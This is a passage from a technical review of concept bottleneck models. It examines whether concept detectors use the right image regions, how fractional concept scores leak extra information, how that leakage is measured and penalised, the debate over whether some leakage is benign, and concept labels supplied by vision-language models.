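To compute this quantity, one keeps the fruit unchanged, searches for the background that changes the "red fruit" score the most, and averages the largest changes over all concepts. A value of 1 means that irrelevant pixels can move a score from one end of the scale to the other. Despite its name, this quantity differs from leakage, which is the extra information that concept scores can carry.

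Locality intervention tests changes that occur naturally in the data:

(1/*k*) Σⱼ max |*g*ⱼ(*x*″) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)|, over every *x*″ in the dataset with the same label for concept *j*.

This compares the picture with real pictures that have the same concept label but differ in other ways. The formula fixes only the label, not the pixels of the local region. That makes no difference when the drawn squares are identical, but the tails in two photographs of white tails can differ. A high value on photographs therefore doesn't prove that the detector used the surroundings.

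Locality masking tests the effect of covering part of the picture. Let *M*ⱼ(*x*) be the picture with the region of concept *j* painted over in a constant colour. There are two scores:

relevant masking = (1/*k*) Σⱼ |*g*ⱼ(*M*ⱼ(*x*)) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)|

irrelevant masking = (1/*k*) Σⱼ average over *i* of |*g*ⱼ(*M*ᵢ(*x*)) − *g*ⱼ(*x*)|,

where *i* runs over the concepts whose regions don't overlap with that of *j*. A detector that respects locality should have a high first score and a low second one. Painted-over pictures are unlike the training data, though usually less so than adversarial ones.

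### Masking birds, scenes and shapes

Raman and colleagues applied masking to CUB, to ten kinds of object in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and to drawings they generated. Each location in a drawing holds either a square or a triangle, and the concepts are which shape is at each location. The researchers compared a standard CBM with two later designs. A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number, and a ProbCBM represents it by a probability distribution over vectors.

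| Data | Model | Relevant masking | Irrelevant masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| Birds | ProbCBM | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| Scenes | Standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Scenes | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Scenes | ProbCBM | 0.024 | 0.008 |
| Drawings | Standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Drawings | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Drawings | ProbCBM | 0.384 | 0.329 |

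In the bird images, covering the tail changes the scores for tail concepts barely more than covering another part does. Small changes alone would prove little, because most of the 112 concepts are absent from any one picture, and a detector that correctly scores "red tail" near zero should still do so when the tail is covered. But Raman and colleagues also separately examined the tail concepts that the detector had scored with at least 75% confidence, and even large masks did not reduce that confidence much.

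They recommend CEMs and ProbCBMs for better locality, mainly because these designs had lower locality leakage on the drawings (0.724 and 0.635, against 1.000 for the standard CBM). The masking results make this advice doubtful, because on the birds the scores of both designs barely respond to any mask, including one over the concept itself. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, later found the same with blurring. Blurring the relevant body part lowered a CEM's concept score by 0.034 on average, only 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and the concept scores would have given a reader little indication of why.

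### Architecture, training and data

To find out what makes detectors less local, Raman and colleagues trained networks of three to seven layers on the drawings. All of them reached perfect accuracy on both concepts and task, but locality leakage was at least 0.4 in every network and above 0.9 in all the seven-layer ones. Deeper networks usually have more parameters, and each of their units can depend on a larger area of the image, but leakage in seven-layer networks still reached 1.0 when the researchers held either of these constant. Depth doesn't seem to be a general cause, though. In simpler, fully connected networks with 15 units per layer, leakage was 0.97 with one layer, 0.57 with two and 0.74 with three.

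Changes to training helped little. Detectors trained for 30 or more passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy and leakage of at least 0.9. A strong penalty on large weights reduced leakage to 0.5 but also lowered accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds deliberately misleading examples, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9.

The training data had a clearer effect, at least on locality intervention. Raman and colleagues trained detectors on between a quarter and all of the concept combinations in the training set. With half the combinations, locality intervention fell to 0.06 on drawings with eight shapes and to 0.14 on birds and scenes. They attribute the effect to the variety of combinations. However, removing combinations also removes the pictures that show them, so the detectors trained on less variety also had fewer examples.

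A theorem in the same work explains why variety should matter. Suppose a detector has to judge "white tail" and already knows some other concepts perfectly. It has *s* clues of the form "if the chest is white, the tail is white". Each clue is right at least a fraction 1 − α of the time when it applies, and each applies to at least a fraction β of pictures. The detector goes through the clues in order, gives the answer of the first one that applies, and answers "no" if none does. According to the theorem, its error is at most

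α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The first term accounts for errors from wrong clues, and the second for errors on pictures to which no clue applies. With ten clues, α = 0.05 and β = 0.3, the bound is 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.08. A detector could therefore be about 92% accurate on tails without using any of the pixels that show the tail.

The proof multiplies the clues' probabilities, which assumes that the clues are independent, but the theorem doesn't state this condition. If the ten clues all apply to the same pictures, 70% of pictures have no clue, not 3%. Features of birds tend to come in sets, so the formula overestimates how well such a detector would do. The theorem also shows only that such a detector can exist, not that training will find it. Whatever the exact bound, the more reliably other concepts predict a concept, the fewer labels a detector gets wrong by ignoring the concept itself.

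### Can locality fail without a shortcut?

Raman and colleagues make the stronger claim that detectors can rely on the wrong part of the input even when the data contain no shortcut. Their drawings are a fair test of this because the shape in one location gives no information about the shape in another.

Whether the standard CBM uses the right part of the input depends on the measure. Its locality leakage was 1.000, the worst possible. But painting over a different shape changed its scores by only 0.052, while painting over the right one changed them by 0.500. These results are close to what a perfectly local detector would show if it gave the same answer for every blank location, since that answer would be right half the time. This suggests that the detector does use the right location on ordinary drawings. The leakage score came from an adversarial search that could set all pixels outside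 that location to any values, producing images unlike anything in training. When Raman and colleagues added a penalty for straying far from the original drawing, they could still find slightly altered drawings with leakage near 1.

The claim therefore holds in the sense that irrelevant pixels can control the score. This doesn't show that the detector learned to infer one shape from another, and there was no link between shapes for it to learn. Its fault is different from relying on a crust to detect an ulcer. This fault matters a great deal if someone might tamper with the input, but much less to someone reading an explanation of an unaltered image.

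The results for the CEM and the ProbCBM are harder to justify, because painting over an unrelated shape changed their scores by about a third of the scale, nearly as much as painting over the relevant one. However, every location in the training drawings held a shape, so these models were not trained on blank locations either.

### Concepts that always appear together

Real photographs contain many shortcuts. In CUB, for example, a blue forehead nearly always comes with a blue crown. Heidemann and colleagues studied the effect in computer-generated scenes of two to four solid shapes, where they could set how often a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball made of flat triangles) appeared together. They trained detectors at correlations from 0 to 1 and tested them on scenes where the two shapes were uncorrelated.

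As the correlation between the torus and the icosphere increased, accuracy on the torus stayed high, but accuracy on the icosphere dropped once the correlation reached about 0.9, and sooner with less training data. At a correlation of 1, the detector was 99.5% accurate on the torus and 43.1% on the icosphere. It had evidently learned the easier shape and used it to predict both. But when cubes and spheres always appeared together, the detector learned neither properly, with accuracy of 66.1% on cubes and 78.4% on spheres. Correlating cubes with toruses also reduced accuracy on cylinders, which were not part of the pair, to 77.2%, probably because the network normally uses some of the same features for cubes and cylinders.

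The high threshold is partly reassuring, because a detector can work despite a strong correlation if it gets enough examples of each concept without the other. But, as with the crust detector, a standard test set didn't reveal the failures. Heidemann and colleagues therefore suggest splitting the test pictures into those with both concepts or neither, and those with only one. On CUB, accuracy on pictures with only one concept fell as the correlation between the two concepts rose. Such pictures, like those of boats ashore, can be scarce. In a collection of German traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs of concepts had enough pictures for the comparison.

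Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, asked whether an ordinary CBM learns to use the right regions of an image when the data are good. They generated 10,000 pictures of three playing cards each. The concepts were the individual cards, such as "four of clubs", and the task was to name the poker hand. In one version of the dataset, the cards were random. In another, each type of hand appeared in many different card combinations. A third version used only 11 cards, and each type of hand always consisted of the same three.

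Layer-wise relevance propagation, a saliency method, measured what share of the positive evidence for a card lay on that card rather than on the other two. In the first two versions, the share was mostly 70% to 80%. For a network without concept training, it was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. In the third version, the share was low for most cards. For example, the two and the four of hearts always appeared together, so the labels contained no information for distinguishing them. The four of clubs appeared in two different hands, and its detector did use the right card.

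All three versions had concept accuracy above 99.9%, and the third had the highest, at 99.99%. Every label in all three was also correct, so the comparison is clear evidence that the combinations of concepts matter. It doesn't test whether accurate annotation matters, which is the other condition that Furby and colleagues consider essential.

Support is weaker in the second dataset, CheXpert, which contains 224,316 chest X-rays with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "edema" (excess fluid). On average, less than 40% of the positive evidence for any concept fell inside the outlines that radiologists had drawn. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 70% to 80% for cards, because it is measured over the whole image and the outlines may cover only a small part of it. When the same findings always appeared together in the data, the maps for different findings highlighted much the same area.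 When the combinations varied, the maps differed, but the share of evidence inside the outlines rose for some findings and fell for others.

Software extracted the X-ray labels from radiology reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present, so the labels were far from perfect. The researchers made the maps with Guided Grad-CAM, which builds on guided backpropagation, a method that failed the random-weights check. The X-ray results are consistent with the conclusion drawn from the cards, but wouldn't establish it on their own.

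### One set of labels for a whole species

Much of the evidence against CBMs comes from CUB, whose usual labels are an extreme case of fixed combinations. One annotator judged each photograph, and Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species to reduce noise. Every photograph of a species therefore has the same 112 labels, even if a branch hides the tail or the bird is a female with different plumage.

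Saralajew and colleagues found that the species labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only about 82% of the time. A detector that followed the annotators exactly would thus score about 82% against the species labels, but standard CBMs score 95%. The individual annotations also contain errors, but filtering out uncertain ones raised agreement only to 84%. A detector can reach 95% by recognising the species and reproducing its list of attributes, but it's hard to see how it could do so from the visible parts alone.

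Saralajew and colleagues built a detector that scores each concept from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so they could trace a score to its patch without a saliency method. With species labels, the patch lay close to the correct body part for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. The detector was mostly using the head, the best guide to the species, as a proxy for bodies, wings and tails. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, but still only 8% for tails and 4% for legs.

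Restricting a detector to small patches doesn't guarantee locality, because the detector can choose the wrong patch. Concept accuracy against the species labels also fell, from 95.8% for a network with access to the whole image to 90.4% with 33-pixel patches and 76.2% with 9-pixel patches. Some of that loss comes from removing a shortcut, and some from removing information the detector needs, since a tiny patch can't show the shape of a wing.

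The results of changing the labels support Furby and colleagues' argument about annotation, but the new labels differ from the old in two ways. They match the individual photographs better, and their combinations vary more. The poor results for tails and legs suggest that better labels won't be enough for small parts.

### When surroundings are legitimate evidence

Some would say that a detector does nothing wrong when it infers a tail from a head, since people also infer what they can't see. A birdwatcher who recognises a species by its head can usually tell the colour of a tail hidden behind a branch. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that some CUB photographs hide the tail, and that a detector can then predict its colour only from something else, such as the chest. A perfectly local detector would make no prediction about tail colour for these photographs.

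Whether such an inference counts as spurious depends partly on what one wants from the model. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that researchers usually object to a correlation because it is irrelevant to the task, won't hold on new data, isn't one a human would use, or could cause harm. They rarely use the statistical definition, a correlation that isn't causal. Most of the four objections don't apply to the birdwatcher's inference, which holds wherever the species looks the same, is one that humans make, and harms nobody. All four apply to a pneumonia detector that Bell and Wang describe, which relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of chest X-rays.

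Although he also worked on the locality measures, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that when the list of concepts leaves out something the task requires, concept representations must contain some extra information for the model to be accurate and respond well to corrections. He accepts that relying on spurious correlations is a legitimate concern but considers it a problem of neural networks in general.

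But an explanation, unlike a count of boats, has to identify the evidence the model used. Suppose a CBM attributes its species prediction to a white tail that is out of sight. If the detector recognised the species from the head and inferred the tail from that, the explanation is circular, like inferring a bathtub from the bathroom. If the model also has a head concept, it counts the same evidence twice. A birdwatcher who said the tail must be white because the head is that of this species would clearly be making an inference, not reporting an observation. Raman and colleagues don't deny that detectors can be accurate this way, but they object that the explanation is no longer trustworthy and that changes elsewhere in the picture can affect the score.

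Corrections have the same problem here as with the crust detector, because the task predictor learned to treat "white tail" as evidence about the species rather than the tail. Saralajew and colleagues point this out, but they tested whether scores depend on the expected evidence and did not test the results of corrections, so the size of this effect is still unknown.

Much of the disagreement arises because the label can be read in two ways. "White tail" can mean that the bird has a white tail or that the photograph shows one. The bird's surroundings are good evidence that it has a white tail but poor evidence that the tail is visible, which is what a user who sees the label beside a picture will probably assume it means. CUB's annotators could record that a part wasn't visible, but the majority vote gives every photograph of a species the same label.

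## Extra information carried in concept scores

Human concept labels are usually yes or no, but a detector usually outputs a fractional score, which can carry information beyond whether the concept is present. Suppose two photographs both show ulcers and get scores of 0.81 and 0.93. If larger ulcers tend to get higher scores, the task predictor can use the score to estimate size, even though the concept "ulcer" doesn't include size. This is called leakage, and it can occur even in a detector that respects locality.

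### Telling odd from even with detectors for 4 and 5

Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated leakage in 2021 with pictures of handwritten digits. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test pictures, then trained a detector for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a task predictor that used the two scores to decide whether a digit was odd or even. The correct label for both concepts was always no, and half the remaining digits were odd, so a task predictor given the true labels could only guess and would be right 50% of the time. With the detector's scores, it was right 69% of the time.

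Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) ran a close variant in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* and got 67% accuracy. When they rounded the concept scores to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5%, so the useful information was in the fractional values.

A detector's score in effect measures how far an input lies from the boundary between yes and no. Here every picture was on the "no" side, but some were further from the boundary than others. The score for "is a 4" largely followed a picture's position along the direction in which the pictures differed most (correlation −0.72). That position alone is enough to predict odd or even with 86% accuracy. The scores therefore roughly described the whole picture, although they were named after concepts unrelated to it.

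Lockhart and colleagues give a simpler example with four groups of points on a plane. The concept is whether a point lies above the middle line, and the task is to predict a second label. If the score is 1 / (1 + e^(−height)), the centres of the groups get these scores:

| Height | Concept | Task label | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | No | No | 0.12 |
| −1 | No | Yes | 0.27 |
| 1 | Yes | No | 0.73 |
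| 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.88 |

Knowing the concept doesn't help predict the task label, because the points on each side of the line are split evenly between the two labels. The concept score can still be used to predict the label, because each group of points has its own range of scores. When points were scattered around the group centres, the scores predicted the task label with 86% accuracy, compared with 50% for the rounded scores.

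The amount of leaked information depends partly on technical choices that no user would see as changing a concept. In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues got 74.5% accuracy from the true concept labels and 95.9% from the detector's raw scores. Compressing the scores into the range from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy to 89.5%. The concepts and the task were the same throughout, so a CBM's accuracy is a poor measure of how well its concepts account for the answer.

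### A task with one concept left out

In a second experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used three independent concepts, each present half the time. The answer was yes if at least two were present. They trained the detector and the task predictor jointly but supplied labels for only two of the concepts.

The answer is yes if both labelled concepts are present and no if neither is. If only one is present, the answer depends entirely on the missing concept. This happens in half of the yes cases and half of the no cases, so in a quarter of yes-no pairs, both cases have only one labelled concept present. A predictor with only the two true labels can rank these pairs correctly only half the time, by chance, but can rank all other pairs correctly. The best possible AUROC is therefore 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A network trained on the true labels achieved exactly that, while the CBM achieved 0.999.

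The CBM could do this only by passing information about the third concept through the scores for the other two. Either score alone predicted the third concept with an AUROC of about 0.75, whereas a score with no information about that concept would give 0.5. Each score also predicted its own concept with an AUROC of at least 0.97, so an ordinary test of the detector would have shown little wrong.

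### Why the obvious remedies fall short

Margeloiu and colleagues found leakage in jointly trained CBMs and suggested training the detector without reference to the task. Mahinpei and colleagues trained the parity detector this way, but its scores still leaked information. Separate training does not optimize the detector to carry extra information, but its fractional scores can still carry it.

Another idea is to add spare units with no concept label to the bottleneck, so that the missing information might collect there instead of in the named scores. In the task with the omitted concept, a spare unit predicted that concept well in some training runs and badly in others. The two named scores still predicted it with AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69.

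Concept whitening, a technique from 2020, makes the dimensions of a network's internal representation uncorrelated and aligns some of them with concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues applied it to deciding whether a digit from 1 to 6 is less than 4. They aligned one dimension with "is a 1" and another with "is a 2", and left out "is a 3". A small network could still identify any of the three digits from any single dimension with over 95% accuracy. One reason is that each dimension was a grid of activations, and the standard purity checks reduce that grid to one number. Another is that zero correlation rules out only straight-line relationships. For example, if *x* is spread evenly between −1 and 1, *x* and *x*² are uncorrelated even though *x* determines *x*².

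Rounding each score to yes or no removes the information in the fractions. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a complete fix, but Mahinpei and colleagues are less sure. They defined meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random, then used them to classify digits as odd or even. With 100 such concepts, unrounded scores gave 92% accuracy, and rounded scores still gave 78%. Saralajew and colleagues found something similar in a standard CBM trained on bird photographs with species-wide labels. A linear classifier could recover the species with 69.0% accuracy from the unrounded scores and 68.5% from the rounded ones.

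The disagreement is partly about how to define leakage. A hundred yes-or-no answers can identify a great many things, even when those answers are the true labels. So if leakage means information beyond what the true labels carry, these results don't prove that rounded scores leak. Rounded scores can still leak through their errors. For example, if a detector named "ulcer" responds to crust, its mistakes carry information about crust even after rounding.

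Rounding also discards uncertainty about the concept. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the answer depended on that uncertainty, and rounded scores gave only 52% accuracy. When they ran the detector many times with random units switched off, rounded each result, and took the average, accuracy rose to 95%. On the four groups of points, where any success would be due to leakage, accuracy stayed at 50%. The method may leak more elsewhere, because their datasets were all small and the average is still a fraction.

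### What the weight on "tremor" measures

In the earlier example of diagnosing Parkinson's disease, Mahinpei and colleagues warn that a large positive weight on "increased tremors" doesn't show that tremor is strongly linked to the disease in the data, though a neurologist will read it that way. If the tremor score also varies with how slowly the patient moves, the weight reflects both signs, and the neurologist can't separate them. Tremor could even be useless for the diagnosis and still get a large weight, just as the "is a 4" score was useful for telling odd digits from even ones when none of the digits was a 4.

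In an experiment with a whitened network, the weights misrepresented how much each concept mattered. "Is a 1" and "is a 2" matter equally for whether a digit is less than 4, but their dimensions had weights of 0.874 and 0.056. This was a single network, chosen because its concepts were well aligned by the standard checks, so we can't tell from it how often weights are this far off.

Leakage also affects corrections to concept scores. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the cells look. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the grade score also carries some information about spread, a clinician who corrects the grade overwrites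 that information, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to the correction.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues define leakage with two quantities from information theory. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about *y*, which is one bit for a fair coin. The mutual information *I*(*a*; *y*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces that uncertainty. Write *c*ᵢ for the true label of concept *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ for the detector's score, and *y* for the task label. The concepts-task leakage of concept *i* is

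CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)] / *H*(*y*)).

In the task with three concepts, each true label removes 0.19 bits of the one bit of uncertainty about the answer. If a score removed 0.50 bits, its CTL would be 0.31.

Interconcept leakage is information about other concepts beyond what the true labels share:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ))).

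A model's overall scores are the averages over concepts and over pairs of concepts.

To test these measures against an independent sign of leakage, Parisini and colleagues replaced all of a model's concept scores with the true labels and compared its accuracy with that of a task predictor trained on true labels from the start. A model that relies on leaked information should be less accurate than that predictor. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this shortfall and CTL ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84 for pictures of coloured solids, and the correlation with ICL ranged from 0.41 to 0.86. For an older measure, the oracle impurity score, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82, and the measure was clearly positive even for models with rounded concept scores.

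Two of the models for coloured solids show that high accuracy does not rule out reliance on extra information in the concept scores. Both identified the concepts and the task label essentially perfectly, and they differed only in the weight λ that training put on the concept labels. Replacing the scores with the true concept labels left one model's task accuracy intact but reduced the other's by 67 percentage points. The replacement can hardly have changed which concepts were marked present, since the detector already had those right. It removed only the fractional values, which the second model's task predictor depended on.

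Parisini and colleagues identify several causes of leakage. One is a small λ, though raising it never eliminated leakage, and very high values sometimes increased leakage again. Another is a score that can express more than the label needs, such as an unbounded number for a yes-or-no concept. Leakage also increased in 14 of 15 comparisons when concepts were removed from the list, and in 7 of 9 when the task predictor was too simple for the task. The last result is a problem for CBMs because developers choose linear task predictors to make the weights readable. If the true relationship isn't linear, training can encode the missing complexity in the concept scores, where people can't read it.

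A model can have a low leakage score without using its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a set of artificial benchmarks for CBMs, reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM and 0.002 for an energy-based one, which rates how well concepts and labels fit together. The energy-based model's score is so low because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. CTL also examines one concept at a time, so it misses information that appears only in combinations of several scores. And because CTL subtracts the true label's information from the score's, a poor detector gets a zero if it loses as much information about its own concept as it gains from elsewhere.

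### Whether the design contains a bottleneck at all

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a score for containing its concept but never penalises it for containing anything else. A bottleneck unit that somehow encoded the entire photograph would satisfy the objective, provided one could recover the concept from it. They argue that a real bottleneck needs a second condition,

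*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *x* | *c*ᵢ) = 0,

which means that to anyone who already knows whether the concept is present, the score reveals nothing more about the input *x*.

Their minimal CBM adds a penalty that pulls the scores of all inputs with a concept towards one fixed value and the scores of all inputs without it towards another. To test this, they withheld some task-related properties from the concept labels and measured what share of the uncertainty about those properties the scores removed, beyond what the labels removed. In the table, the figure after the arrow is for the strongest penalty.

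| Images | Withheld information in scores (%) | Task accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled scenes (MPI3D) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
| Controlled scenes (Shapes3D) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 30.1 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

In the controlled scenes, the concepts carry little information about the task label, yet the standard CBM was almost never wrong, because most of its accuracy came from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues regard the lower accuracy with the penalty as a truer measure of what the concepts can predict. The case for the penalty is weaker for photographs, since on CIFAR-10 it lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the withheld information. They acknowledge that complete removal is difficult when images vary a lot.

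Scores also carry information irrelevant to the task. In Shapes3D, a standard CBM's scores removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which does not affect the answer. This is consistent with the parity experiment, where the detector had no task.

Almudévar and colleagues describe a related problem with corrections. Training a CBM doesn't determine which internal value means a concept is present, so developers often insert a value near the top of the range seen in training, such as the 95th percentile, when a user switches a concept on. If high values also go with large ulcers, switching "ulcer" on has the same effect as reporting a large ulcer.

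*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports better results with a similar penalty, which reduced leakage and raised accuracy on both concepts and the task. But it measures leakage with the oracle impurity score and the niche impurity score. Parisini and colleagues found that the niche score was high even for models with rounded concept scores and tended to fall as leakage rose. The accuracy gains may well be real, but the reduction in leakage needs to be confirmed with other measures.

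### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts much of this evidence but draws the opposite conclusion. His argument from incomplete concept lists applies widely, because labels are expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need. He doubts that anyone would use a model made inaccurate by an incomplete list, so he proposes controlling leakage instead of eliminating it.

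CUB's concept list is far from complete. Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the 112 concept labels that annotators gave to individual photographs, and the best one identified the species only 37.5% of the time, while published CBMs exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, so 37.5% isn't a strict ceiling, but the concepts visible in a photograph probably can't account for the whole difference.

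Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Suppose each concept's representation has a part *C̄*ᵢ that a correction changes and a remainder *R*ᵢ that it leaves alone, and let *R* be all the remainders together. Sufficiency requires

*I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *X* | *C*),

so that the remainders contain everything in the input that bears on the answer and is missing from the concepts. Localization requires

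*I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ),

where the subscript −*i* means all concepts except *i*. What a concept contributes to the answer must then sit in the part that the user can correct. To encourage both, he adds a term to training that penalises wrong answers after all the concepts have been set to their true values.

He tested this on CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts. One model had 500 unlabelled units in addition to the 22 named ones. A second model had only the named ones and learned its weights from true labels.

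| | With 500 extra units | Named concepts only |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Concept AUROC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The leaky model also responded better to corrections. On average, 4.31 of its five largest weights for each species were on the same concepts as in the model without leakage, compared with 2.01 without the extra training term. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45.

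These results refute the claim that leakage always ruins corrections or scrambles the weights. They are weaker evidence of how much of a decision the named concepts explain, because the overlap compares only the largest individual weights, and 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The model is 26 points more accurate with those units, so they must matter a good deal.

Better predictions after corrections can also be misleading. In a CEM, each concept has one vector for "present" and one for "absent", and a correction selects between them. Parisini and colleagues found that when training includes corrections, a CEM can put more information about the answer into whichever vector is correct for the picture. A user's correction then improves the prediction partly by selecting the vector with this extra information. They found this on two of five datasets, including CUB.

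The two conditions don't guarantee that a correction will help, either. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in the follow-up *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds. For example, suppose the diagnosis depends only on whether there is an ulcer, the detector is wrong on 10% of photographs, and an unlabelled unit switches on for exactly those photographs. The task predictor learns to reverse the ulcer score whenever that unit is on, so it is always right. If a doctor corrects the score, the unit stays on, so the task predictor reverses the corrected score and gets the diagnosis wrong.

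Verghese and colleagues also found that Espinosa Zarlenga's training term, which considers only the case where the user corrects every concept, doesn't reliably prevent harm when the user corrects just a few. Partial correction is more common, because few people will check a hundred scores. They propose also penalizing any correction along the way that makes the answer worse. Using both terms made harmful corrections substantially rarer and less damaging without much loss of accuracy.

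Mahinpei and colleagues would rather repair the list of concepts, and they treat a gap between graded and rounded scores as a sign that it needs work. In their example, "is an apple" and "is a grapefruit" don't help predict which fruit will sell, but "is a small apple" and "is an acidic grapefruit" predict it perfectly. Parisini and colleagues conclude that if no better concepts are available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based model with that data. Espinosa Zarlenga would use the leaky model then. The choice depends on whether the user mainly needs accurate answers or a full explanation of them.

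### What a partial explanation can claim

If Espinosa Zarlenga is right, several claims about leaky models still hold. A score can indicate whether the named property is present, since the concept AUROC barely changed. A user can expect corrections to help on average if the developers trained the model for this and tested corrections of a few concepts at a time. An explanation can also name concepts that contributed to the answer, which he argues is useful because experts' explanations are often partial too.

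Without leakage, a model's prediction follows from the listed concepts alone, even when the prediction is wrong. Leakage removes this kind of faithfulness, which was the main reason for building a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list is incomplete, models without leakage can't fully explain their predictions either. But although a bird's species depends on more than the 22 listed properties, a model without leakage uses only those properties to predict it, so they fully explain its prediction.

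Saralajew and colleagues trained a CEM on the labels for individual photographs, and it identified 67.5% of species. A linear classifier recovered the species 68.6% of the time from the hidden vectors behind the concept scores, but only 52.2% of the time from the scores themselves, which are what a user would see. The researchers agree that some leakage may be benign, but they want developers to identify where the additional accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

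The weight on "tremor" keeps its ordinary meaning only if the extra information is stored elsewhere. A model with separate unlabelled units can store it there, though it may not do so without suitable training. A standard CBM has only one number per concept, so leaked information is mixed into that number, and correcting the concept erases it. Espinosa Zarlenga trained standard CBMs on animal photographs with 9 of 85 concepts. His extra training term made them more accurate than models without leakage before any correction, but their accuracy fell once he began correcting concepts.

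## Concept labels supplied by another model

Many recent CBMs train on surrogate labels from a VLM instead of human labels. The detector learns the VLM's definition of each word, including any spurious features the VLM associates with it, such as water or crust. It can also add shortcuts of its own.

### Scores, boxes and questions

The label-free CBM, a design from 2023, takes its labels from CLIP, a VLM that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns pictures and phrases into vectors, and the surrogate label for concept *j* is a similarity score,

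*c̃*ⱼ(*x*) = sim(vector of picture *x*, vector of phrase *t*ⱼ),

which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. Training then adjusts a new concept layer until its outputs follow these scores. LaBo, also from 2023, skips that step and gives CLIP's scores directly to the task predictor.

CLIP returns a score for any phrase, even one that no photograph could show. Developers often ask a language model to describe each class and use the resulting phrases as concepts. Debole and colleagues found "loud, rasping voice" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" among the concepts that label-free CBMs used to classify birds. A score for a rasping voice may still help identify a species, since CLIP learned from text that people wrote about pictures, but it can't measure anything visible in the photograph.

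Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, replaced the scores with boxes from Grounding DINO, a model that draws a box around each part of a picture that matches a phrase and gives the box a confidence value. A concept got the label 1 if at least one of its boxes exceeded a confidence threshold, and 0 otherwise. During training they also cropped some pictures to a single box and labeled the crop with only that box's concept, which should discourage the detector being trained from relying on the background. They expected the boxes to filter out concepts that can't be seen, but Debole and colleagues still found "a loud caw" in the filtered list for birds.

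The third method is to ask a language model that accepts images a question such as "Does the image contain a white belly?" and use its yes or no answer as the label. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 this way in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* to label concepts they had extracted from a trained network. To save money, they showed GPT-4.1 25 images at a time in a grid, which was slightly less accurate than showing one at a time.

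### Labels that already contain the answer

Two of these procedures can pass the task label into the concept labels. Srivastava and colleagues use Grounding DINO to check each picture only for the concepts on its class's list. If the list for cardinals includes "red crest" but not "yellow belly", no picture of a cardinal can get the label "yellow belly", whatever it shows. In the extreme case, a detector that accepted every phrase would give each picture its class's whole list, and the labels would encode only the class. De Santis and colleagues identify this step as a source of leakage.

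Debole and colleagues built a simple baseline from the answers of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. Their prompt gives the image's class before asking about the concept. A model given the species can answer from what it learned about that species in training, without using the image. On CUB, such answers would score well against the human labels, which are species-wide.

### How well VLM labels match human ones

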